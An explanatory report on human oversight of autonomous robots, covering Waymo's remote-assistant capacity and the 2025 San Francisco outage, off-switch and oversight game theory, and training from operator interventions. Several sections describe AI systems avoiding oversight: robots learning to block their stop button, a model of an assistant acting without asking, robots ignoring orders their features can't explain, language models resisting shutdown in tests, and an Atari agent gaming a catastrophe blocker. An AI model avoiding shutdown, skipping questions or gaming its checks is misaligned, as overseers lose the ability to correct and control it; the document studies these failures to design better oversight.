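Even an assistant who never makes a mistake can deal with only so many cars. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists, worked out a simple measure of the limit, called fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can manage alone before it needs attention, known as neglect time, and how long a person needs to deal with it, known as interaction time:

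fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If each robotaxi sent two requests an hour and each took an assistant 30 seconds, a car would need one minute of attention an hour, so one assistant could handle 60 cars (a fan-out of 60). These rates are invented because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones. At these rates, a fleet of 3,000 would keep 50 of Waymo's 70 assistants busy on average, leaving 20 free.

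Waymo seems to have enough remote assistants to answer its cars' requests. If requests arrive randomly and independently, a standard queueing formula gives only about a 1 in 200 chance that a request finds all 70 assistants busy. The real chance could be lower, because not every car is on the road at once and the cars settle most questions themselves. It could also be higher, because assistants take only the kinds of request they are certified for, so the number who can answer a particular question may be well below 70.

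Interaction time includes the time an assistant needs to understand the scene. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, call this the context-switch cost, since an operator who turns to a new car must reconstruct the scene from scratch. If this adds 15 seconds to each request, the fan-out falls from 60 cars to 40, and the same fleet needs 75 assistants, so 70 can't keep up.

Peng and colleagues propose a program that rates the urgency of each car's planned path from 0 to 10, so that operators can deal with the worst cases first. It could in principle also flag cars that haven't asked for help. However, the program works from a short message that lists the lanes, the objects the car has detected and its planned path, but includes no video. A car that failed to detect a construction closure would probably leave it out of the message, and the planned path might then look safe.

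Even with enough assistants, a small error rate can produce regular mistakes at this scale. At the assumed rates, the assistants answer 6,000 requests an hour, so 99.9% accuracy would still leave six wrong answers an hour. Most would probably be harmless, such as a wrong answer about whether a car needs cleaning, but a few could be dangerous, such as one about a school bus.

Now suppose that something makes every car ask three times as often. The fleet needs 150 assistants and has 70, so a queue forms. If the cars stop while they wait, the queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

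70 assistants × 120 answers an hour = 8,400 answers an hour

8,400 ÷ 6 requests per car per hour = 1,400 cars

When requests triple, the fleet goes from almost no cars waiting to more than half of the 3,000 standing still at any time, possibly in the middle of the road. Most of this change happens within half an hour. Each car then drives for ten minutes and waits for more than eleven.

The calculation assumes that a car can neither finish its journey nor park safely without an answer, and that no car resolves its own question while it waits. Both assumptions are reasonable for some requests and wrong for others, so the result depends heavily on what each car does while waiting. It would be much less severe if cars could finish their journeys or park safely without an answer.

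### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the paper, a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow answers in some cases added to the congestion.

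In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 829 vehicles that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that the company's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, an average of about two per vehicle.

The backlog also affected city dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to cars. Dispatchers therefore had trouble reaching anyone who could move a stalled robotaxi out of a fire engine's way. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and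 blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders.

Dark signals alone do not seem to account for the backlog. If the cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 signals they crossed and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the answers would have taken about 58 hours of work. That would have kept five or six assistants busy over the 11 hours of the peak, or 29 if all the requests had come within two hours. Waymo said two months later that it had about 70 assistants on duty, though the number in December may have been different.

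So the requests must have come in a sharp burst, taken much longer to answer, reached only some of the staff, or included many that had nothing to do with confirming a signal. The last is plausible because a car that waits in an intersection blocks other cars, whose software may then need help with the obstruction, so each late answer creates more requests. Waymo has not published enough for outsiders to tell which of these mattered most.

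Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised some of the same possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, soon after the outage. He suggests that the company may have lacked a good way to rank, assign and reassign requests when there were too many. He was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, because clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, and a system that treats every car as a separate request may not find that order. He also wonders whether assistants gave advice that the cars would not accept. Smith presents these ideas as speculation.

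Smith is also concerned about what a car does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or parks out of the way, a slow answer does little harm. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith says it arguably shouldn't be called fully self-sufficient, because it depends on a person to keep the road safe. Aurora's requirement that a truck stay safe when nobody answers is meant to prevent this. A truck that pulls off the freeway probably meets that requirement, but a robotaxi that stops in a dark intersection endangers or obstructs everyone else, even if its own passengers are safe.

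Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right about the queue, but the software also controlled when the cars asked for help and where they waited. Koopman and Cummings both want regulators to set extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, so that companies have to show they can handle large-scale failures (Roy, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and then the cars might not be able to reach an assistant.

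Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It then changed its confirmation rules, which dated from early deployment, and began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". When cars ask for confirmation less often, the queue is shorter, but people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Police officers often direct traffic by hand when the lights fail, as they did in San Francisco, and a car that crosses decisively has to recognise them. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its fleet partly because its cars handled such intersections badly. Nobody has shown that the change in the confirmation rules contributed to this.

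## When will a robot ask for help or accept being stopped?

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo rewrote its rules for when its cars ask a person for confirmation. Engineers can write such rules only for situations they have thought of. A robot could instead calculate, each time, whether a person's answer is worth waiting for. The same calculation applies to being stopped, because a robot that waits for permission gives the person a chance to refuse.

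### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice with one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot's aim is to maximise the action's value to the person, called U, but it has only an estimate of U. It has three options:

- act at once without consulting the person, which is worth the average of U, written E[U]
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
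- propose the action and wait while the person permits it or switches the robot off

A person who knows U and never makes a mistake permits the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U after replacing every loss with zero. This is at least as much as either alternative is worth.

Suppose a delivery robot is considering a shortcut that has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to the operator and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20, perhaps because it blocks somebody's way.

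acting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by waiting because the operator stops it only when the action would do harm, so a stop is no loss by the robot's own measure. This holds only if the software treats the stop as information about U. If stops came at random, like power failures, waiting would be worth less than acting at once.

Real operators make mistakes. Say that the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the shortcut is good or bad:

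waiting = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should wait even for an operator who is wrong 40% of the time.

Now suppose the software wrongly puts the chance of a good shortcut at 0.99. It values acting at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 0.02. If the operator is wrong one time in ten and the true chance is still 0.7, waiting is worth 5.7 and acting 1. But the robot calculates 8.9 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, so it takes the shortcut.

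A robot with a badly specified goal is often certain that its plan is right. A delivery robot whose score leaves out people has no doubt that the route past the school gate is best, because nothing in its score counts against it. The operator knows what is missing, but the robot's calculation gives the operator's opinion almost no value. Inverse Reward Design helps because it has the robot consider several possible goals, so the robot can learn from an operator's refusal.

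Separating the operator's two kinds of mistake shows what a confident robot's calculation penalises. Let s be the share of good actions that the operator wrongly stops, and m the share of bad actions that the operator wrongly permits. The advantage of waiting over acting is:

unsure robot: 6 × (1 − m) − 7 × s

confident robot: 0.2 × (1 − m) − 9.9 × s

An operator who stops every bad action but also one good action in 40 is very useful to the unsure robot, while the confident robot calculates that this operator does slightly more harm than good. People often take over unnecessarily, as many did in the Pong experiment by Huang and colleagues.

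Questions also take up somebody's time. If each question carries a penalty of 1 point, the unsure robot should still ask a reliable operator, since the answer is worth 6 points, but the confident robot should not, since it values the answer at 0.2 points.

### How much doubt a robot needs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case in which the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

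advantage of waiting = σ² × (how steeply permission rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the real value of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions had nothing to do with that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's choices are little evidence of whether the driving is good, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

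In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The game assumes that the person is always available, can be consulted without any downside and knows what the action is worth. These assumptions don't all hold for real operators. An operator looking at a video feed may not see the wheelchair user behind the robot. When the person makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that big mistakes are rarer than small ones. That is a reasonable guess for an unhurried decision, but the remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about a school bus that was loading children. The game also covers a single decision in which the person is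 the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, finding out more and then deciding for itself.

On many robots, a stop button cuts power to the motors regardless of what the software has calculated. The game is then irrelevant to whether the robot will stop, but still relevant to whether it will ask before acting. Asking matters a great deal if nobody is close enough to press the button in time.

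### Orders that the robot can't explain

An operator may also give a robot orders instead of only permitting or refusing its actions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows the true reward but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights in the reward function, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

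If the robot's list of features is right, the best version of this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better in the long run if the person makes mistakes. Eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best option. The robot that always obeys falls furthest behind when the person gives poor orders. A robot also takes longer to learn from such a person.

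The result reverses when features are missing. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, robots that lacked some features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

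The delivery robot shows how a missing feature causes disobedience. The operator orders it to take a detour to keep it away from the children at the school gate. The route past the gate is shorter, and neither route crosses any grass. If the software scores routes only by length and grass, and assumes that extra length is never better, no choice of weights ranks the detour higher. The robot treats the order as a mistake and drives past the school, however many times the operator repeats it.

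Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its list of features may be incomplete. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations, whatever it calculates. For each one, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. The robot estimates the feature weights that make the orders so far most likely, so it should follow almost any first order that its features can explain. If it would often have disobeyed, its list is probably incomplete, and it goes on obeying. The check improved the performance of robots that lacked features and did not reduce that of robots with complete lists.

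The check catches only orders that no weights can explain. If the delivery robot's software allowed for people who like long routes, that preference would explain the detour and the robot would pass the check. The check also needs orders to work with, and an operator who steps in only when something looks wrong may take months to give ten. The model also assumes that the operator's orders reflect what people want, apart from random slips. An operator who follows a company checklist that leaves out the children will order the robot past the school, and the robot will become more confident in the wrong goal.

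### When the robot knows something the operator doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the robot's best policy is sometimes to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

Their example is a software assistant that deletes files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows only which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows only which version the code works on.

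| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user must decide without knowing which code it is. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user approves. Always waiting therefore earns an average of 1 point over all four cases.

The assistant does better to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code:

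(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75

When the user refused on version 1.0, they blocked the +3 payoff as well as the −5. The assistant recovers the +3 by running legacy code without asking. It loses nothing on version 2.0, because legacy code fails harmlessly there and the user was already approving it.

But the assistant could tell the user which code it has. The user could then refuse both bad combinations, which is worth 2 points, and the assistant would never have to act unasked. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can make every decision without any loss. They also show that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often under the best policy.

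In Garber and colleagues' model, more information never lowers the expected result, so a robot that defers less may still serve the person better. This holds only because the robot and the person share the same goal. Garber and colleagues also assume a rational person, a single decision and no penalty for asking. If the robot's goal is wrong, its private knowledge gives it a reason to skip a question that might have exposed the mistake.

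### Questions that nobody acts on

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how the operator responds. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated decisions in which the software either acts or asks, while the person simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The person can change what happens only if the software asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati leave out any power to interrupt software that hasn't asked, to model situations in which forced intervention is too costly or impossible.

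They prove that under two conditions, the software can't gain by acting more independently in a way that leaves the person worse off. First, whenever either side gains by changing its own behaviour, a shared score rises by the same amount. Second, asking is a burden to the software. They recommend that the designer set the costs and penalties so that both conditions hold.

In a simulated grid, lava added after a robot's training made its efficient route dangerous. The simulated person did not know the robot's destination and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava. Over repeated attempts, the robot learned to ask for help near the lava and the person learned to oversee there. Together they reached the destination without touching the lava. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations when two language models played the two roles in tasks that used software tools.

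This is encouraging because the person needed so little skill. But the two sides learned where to pay attention from penalties for touching lava. If a robot's designers forgot to penalise something, the robot would have no reason to ask about it. A street robot would also have to learn this in simulation or from real accidents.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which the robot knows about a danger and still doesn't ask. A warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors have detected that a shelf bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. Tong assigns a value of −840 to going ahead with a bad bracket and +430 with a sound one. The operator thinks that 30% of such proposals are dangerous:

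0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

Since this is positive, the operator would let the robot continue. If the operator takes a question as routine, asking doesn't change that. It would only lose 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf's contents will probably fall into the aisle.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only about dangerous shelves, the operator will infer from the question that the bracket is bad and stop the robot. The robot puts the chance that the operator minds falling stock at 50%, so asking is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

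Real robots also ask about harmless things. Tong's operator should stop the robot if the chance of danger is above about 34%. If 30% of shelves are dangerous, the chance of danger after a question stays above that level even when the robot also asks about 80% of the safe ones. If only 1% are dangerous, the operator would be right to ignore the robot's questions once it asks about more than 2% of the safe ones. When dangers are rare, the robot must therefore ask very few unnecessary questions, unless each question comes with its own evidence, such as a picture of the bracket.

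Operators can also learn from accidents. In Tong's example, each attempt with a bad bracket has a 90% chance of dropping something, and attempts with a sound one never do, so the operator would usually learn that the bracket is bad after one accident. The example assumes that the robot has recognised the danger and weighs it correctly. A robot whose score ignores falling stock could detect the same bad bracket and have no reason to mention it.

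### Asking when several options remain

The robot in these models has probabilities for everything, but real robots need a practical sign that they don't know enough. KnowNo, a method that researchers at Princeton University and Google published in 2023, has the robot ask for help whenever more than one next step is still plausible. For example, suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. The difficulty is deciding how low a score has to be before the robot can rule a step out.

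KnowNo sets this limit with conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The engineers collect sample tasks, say 19, and mark the right next step in each. They note the score that the model gave to that step.
2. They choose how often the robot may wrongly rule out the right step, say 10% of the time. With 19 samples, this makes the second-lowest of the noted scores the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.15.
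3. In a new task, the robot keeps every step that scores at least 0.15. If exactly one is left, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks.

If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one the person means.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranking. If the new task is of the same kind as the samples, the score of its right step is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 tasks. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which happens 2 times in 20. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but then more steps stay on the list and the robot asks for help more often.

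The guarantee holds on average over tasks, and only if the new task resembles the samples. If the engineers collected their samples on an empty campus, it doesn't cover a crowded pavement. It also relies on the judgment of the people who marked the samples. If they marked the route past the school gate as right, a delivery robot could score that route at 0.97, rule out everything else and never ask. A robot that does ask still needs a correct answer, and in Austin the car asked the right question but got a wrong one.

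### Asking to keep the operator's trust

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, made the operator's trust a factor in the robot's decision whether to ask for help. In the experiments, a person watched a simulated robot pick objects from grocery shelves. The robot either tried by itself or asked the person to steer its arm, and the person could interrupt an attempt that looked likely to fail. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded by itself, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the person interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed.

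If the operator never interrupts, the robot should try whenever its chance of success is above 5/7, or about 71%. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time earns an average of 1.6 points per attempt, which is better than asking. But if the operator distrusts the robot and interrupts half of its attempts, whether or not they would have failed, the average drops to 0.8, which is worse than asking.

Mangalindan and colleagues treated a person's trust in the robot as a hidden quantity that is either high or low and changes after each attempt. They used one experiment to estimate how it changes and a second to test a policy based on those estimates. Most participants interrupted more often when their trust was low, especially if an obstacle was in the way of the object. Trust seemed to rise when the robot asked for help in those difficult cases. The policy that accounted for trust earned a higher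 score than one that ignored it.

Every interruption lowers the score. That makes sense when the goal is to put groceries in a bin and both the human and the robot can see whether it has worked. If the robot's goal is wrong, an interruption may be the only thing that prevents harm, and a policy designed to reduce interruptions could make that interruption less likely. Mangalindan and colleagues did not test this.

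### Robots that start without a task

All these methods assume that a robot without a task will do nothing, but the vision-language-action models that control some newer robots don't reliably stay still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each model had 200 attempts with an empty instruction. All six moved the robot every time. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of attempts, and the sixth nearly always moved the arm to the stove.

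The likely reason is that these models' training data contains no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. Every example pairs an instruction with a demonstration of the task, and some engineers delete the moments when the robot stands still.

In these tests, the instruction mostly determined which task the robot did, rather than acting as a starting signal. When given an instruction for another task in the same scene, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model did the new task in 92% and 96% of attempts. With impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", both moved every time and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of attempts. A rule that blocks movement when there is no instruction would therefore help only with empty instructions, and the robot would still move after a misheard one.

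Jang and colleagues tested three remedies. The first added "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. The second was a gate that compared the model's planned movement with the one it planned for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. For the third, they retrained one model three times with some examples where the right response was to keep still. The table shows how often the robot held still when its instruction was empty, vague or nonsense, and how often it completed a real task.

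| Remedy | Held still without a real task | Completed a real task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% in all six models | 75.5–96% |
| Added sentence | 0% in all six models | 1–96% |
| Gate, five models | 96–100% | 67.5–97% |
| Gate, sixth model | 66–100% | 73.5% |
| Retraining, first run | 87.5–100% | 95% |
| Retraining, second run | 1–57% | 91.5% |
| Retraining, third run | 25–81% | 94% |

The added sentence reduced one model's success rate on its real tasks from 75.5% to 1%. The gate worked well for most models, but an engineer would have to test it on each one. After retraining, the robot almost never touched anything when it had no real task, although its arm often drifted more than 5 cm. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three retrained versions still moved every time and completed some other task in 66–70% of attempts.

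These results come from one simulated kitchen with no hazardous tasks, so they show unwanted movement, not harm. They still matter for an operator who relies on the robot to ask for help. A separate planner such as KnowNo could question an ambiguous instruction before passing it to the movement model. But once the movement model receives an instruction, nothing in the models that Jang and colleagues tested assesses whether the robot should start, so they have no measure of doubt about starting that could trigger a question.

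### Learning to avoid the stop button

A robot that keeps learning while it works can learn the wrong thing from being interrupted. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe how this happens in reinforcement learning. The robot estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and occasionally tries random actions to improve its estimates. When an operator stops it, it earns no reward for a while, which lowers its estimates for the actions that led up to the stop. If a random action happens to block the operator's way to the button, that run lasts longer and earns more, so the robot becomes more likely to block the button again, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

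The incentive to disable the button can be large. In Riedl and Harrison's simulated grid, the robot earns 10 points for each step on a target square and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. It earns 9,967 points in a 1,000-step run without interruptions, but 5,655 when a simulated person starts pressing the button occasionally after training ends. So a robot that was still learning and spent 20 extra steps away from the target to disable the button would give up 220 points (11 per step) to gain about 4,300.

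A robot can learn to avoid being stopped even if the stop button is hidden from its sensors, because it can discover that locking a door leads to longer runs. Designers could give the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses during a stop. But if the extra reward is too small, the robot still gains by avoiding the button, and if it is too large, the robot gains by getting itself stopped.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed changing the learning rule in 2016. As Riedl and Harrison describe it, rewards received after an interruption no longer affect the robot's estimates for what came before the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the robot can then learn the task without learning to avoid interruptions, if a new setting in the learning rule changes slowly enough. Riedl and Harrison object that engineers have to find the right speed by trial and error.

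Riedl and Harrison propose that the button connect the robot's software to a simulation of its surroundings. The software keeps working and earning reward there while the operator steers the real robot out of danger. Afterwards, a copy of the software that can't learn drives the real robot back to its task before the original takes over again. Riedl and Harrison have tried the basic idea in simple grid worlds. A street would be much harder to simulate, and the simulated tasks would have to be about as difficult as the real ones. If they were easier, the robot could learn to trigger the button itself.

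The problem doesn't arise in a robot whose software stops learning before deployment, although it could return if a company used records of interrupted runs to train the next version. Language models have also sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this mainly to unclear instructions about which order takes priority, but does not rule out self-preservation.

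Both remedies for learning robots prevent the stop from affecting what the robot learns. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot accepts a stop because the stop is evidence of what people want. Under either remedy, a robot vacuum that keeps dumping out dirt to collect it again would let its owner switch it off as often as necessary, but after each restart it would still try to collect as much dirt as possible.

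## Can an operator's corrections repair the goal?

Switching off the dirt-dumping robot vacuum ends one harmful act, but to prevent another, somebody has to change what caused it, such as the policy, the reward function or a fixed rule.

Repairing the goal, rather than only stopping the robot, matters most when operators miss most of the harm. The operator in the invented example catches only 12% of the harms that a wrong goal causes. Suppose the delivery robot passes the school gate 200 times a year, too close to the children every time. If the operator only stops the robot, about 176 close passes still happen each year. If the first catch leads to a repair that works, only about seven happen before the repair on average (0.88 ÷ 0.12). But a repair can miss the cause, as may have happened when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix.

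Engineers can repair a goal by hand, for instance by adding a penalty for driving close to people. They can also use the operator's corrections as training data. Software records what the operator does after taking over, and training changes the policy or the reward function to fit the recording. There is good evidence that this helps a robot that does the right task badly, but much less evidence that it corrects a wrong goal.

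### When the operator decides to take over

In behavioural cloning, engineers train a policy only to copy recordings of a person, and the policy's small mistakes grow. A car that drifts towards the verge soon reaches a position that the recorded driver was never in, so it has no example to copy and drifts further.

An algorithm called DAgger supplies the missing examples by letting the partly trained policy drive and collecting an expert's action for each situation the policy gets into. At every moment, the original version chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the car follows the expert or the policy. This is awkward for a human expert because the car ignores some of their steering and seems to respond late.

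Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the expert decide who drives (HG stands for "human-gated"):

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy to copy the recording.
2. The policy drives while the expert watches. If the expert thinks the car is getting into danger, they take control by turning the steering wheel.
3. The expert drives the car back to a safe position and presses a button to return control to the policy.
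4. The software stores only these recovery stretches. For each moment, it pairs what the policy could sense with what the expert did.
5. Engineers add the new recordings to the old ones, train a new policy on all of them, and go back to step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tried this with a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. They began with 10,000 recorded actions and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds, with fewer in the last because the policy seldom needed correcting. In a short test afterwards, the policy trained only by copying left the road six times and hit one simulated car. The DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this was too little driving to prove much.

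The expert at step 2 has as little time to react as the operator of a test car. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and respond quickly.

HG-DAgger also learns a warning level from the takeovers. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the software measures how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. The warning level is the average of the most recent quarter of the doubt values recorded at takeovers. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from situations with doubt above this level. Doubt is therefore useful for flagging unfamiliar situations, but less useful for detecting a wrong goal, because networks trained on the same recordings will tend to make the same mistake if all the recordings share it.

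### When the robot decides to ask

HG-DAgger requires one person's full attention. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help instead. An engineer sets a budget, such as asking at 1% of time steps, and the software calculates novelty and risk at each step. Novelty is the disagreement between several copies of the policy, much like doubt in HG-DAgger. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from its current state.

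With a 1% budget, the robot asks for help when either number is higher than in 99% of previous situations. The person then steers until the policy's actions would nearly match theirs and the risk is below its median. The software adds the person's actions to the training data and updates the policy after each attempt.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that threaded a ring over a peg, and on a physical surgical robot that wound a cable around four pegs. The table shows how often each policy succeeded without help after training.

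| Training method | Ring, simulated | Cable, physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 24 of 100 | 0 of 15 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 10 of 15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 12 of 15 |

The difference between 10 and 12 successes could easily be due to chance. When a person could help during the test, both DAgger methods succeeded every time.

The robot's requests also made supervision easier. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks when participants had to watch all three and choose when to step in, and 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, even though participants were also playing a memory card game between requests.

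However, the risk estimate depends on what the engineers count as completing the task. For a delivery robot, that is probably arriving with the parcel. The route past the school gate gives it an excellent chance of arriving, and after a few weeks the route is no longer novel. Neither the risk estimate nor the novelty estimate would then make the robot ask for help, so its operator would never get a chance to correct it. Under HG-DAgger, the expert can take over for a reason the engineers never considered, but only if the expert is watching.

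### Replacing the person with a learned blocker

In an early experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether software could learn to do the operator's job. For *Trial without Error*, they trained software agents to play three Atari games, each with an outcome they treated as a catastrophe. For about the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

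Those decisions became the training data for a second program, the blocker, which learned to predict when the person would step in. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little. It then took over from the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
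| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and one of them could raise the agent's score. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay part of the first level, where points came more easily than on the second. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker's training data probably contained too few examples like this for it to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but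 not to zero.

In the Pong experiments, Saunders and colleagues' blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by an agent they had previously rewarded for entering it. It did so without needing to change the agent's goal. Another agent received the penalties but had no blocker after the first phase. It mostly avoided the zone but never stopped entering it altogether, because it kept forgetting how bad the zone was. The blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent runs.

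Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The agent made mistakes often because it was a beginner. If it had already learned to avoid the zone elsewhere, perhaps one observation in 100,000 would have been a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 67 weeks at 40 hours a week. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent must explore many rooms to encounter every kind of fatal ledge, was at least a year.

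A delivery robot that makes few mistakes resembles the case where oversight takes more human time, and engineers can't slow down street traffic the way Saunders and colleagues slowed down the games.

### Physical robots trained with interventions

In recent work, robots learn more from each intervention, partly because they start from large pretrained models. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran four robot workstations in parallel in *Recova*. Each robot has one policy for the task and another for recovering from mishaps, such as a ring caught on the tip of a peg. A vision-language model monitors the work and calls for an operator when no known recovery succeeds. The next round of training uses the operator's demonstrations, the successful runs and the recoveries that pass a check.

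Average success on four tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5%, and to 87.5% when the robots could also use their recovery skills. On one task, the rate of human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, 2026) studies a robot arm that did most of a movement well but often failed at the final, precise step. Instead of copying the operator's corrections, the software uses them to learn when the policy needs adjusting and which directions of adjustment to try. Reinforcement learning then finds the adjustment that earns the most reward. Average success on three tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

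In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' takeovers. People labeled whether each attempt succeeded. A second model learned from these labels to predict how far the robot was from finishing, and the training marked which actions brought it closer than expected. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On some of the hardest tasks, failures roughly halved and the robots did more than twice as much work in the same time.

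These are large improvements, but all three studies measure success at a task that the researchers had defined correctly. None gave a robot the wrong goal to see whether corrections would fix it, and the methods suggest different answers:

- In Singh's method, the reward has the final say. If it leaves out people, an operator's correction away from them only suggests where to search, and the search can still settle on the old route.
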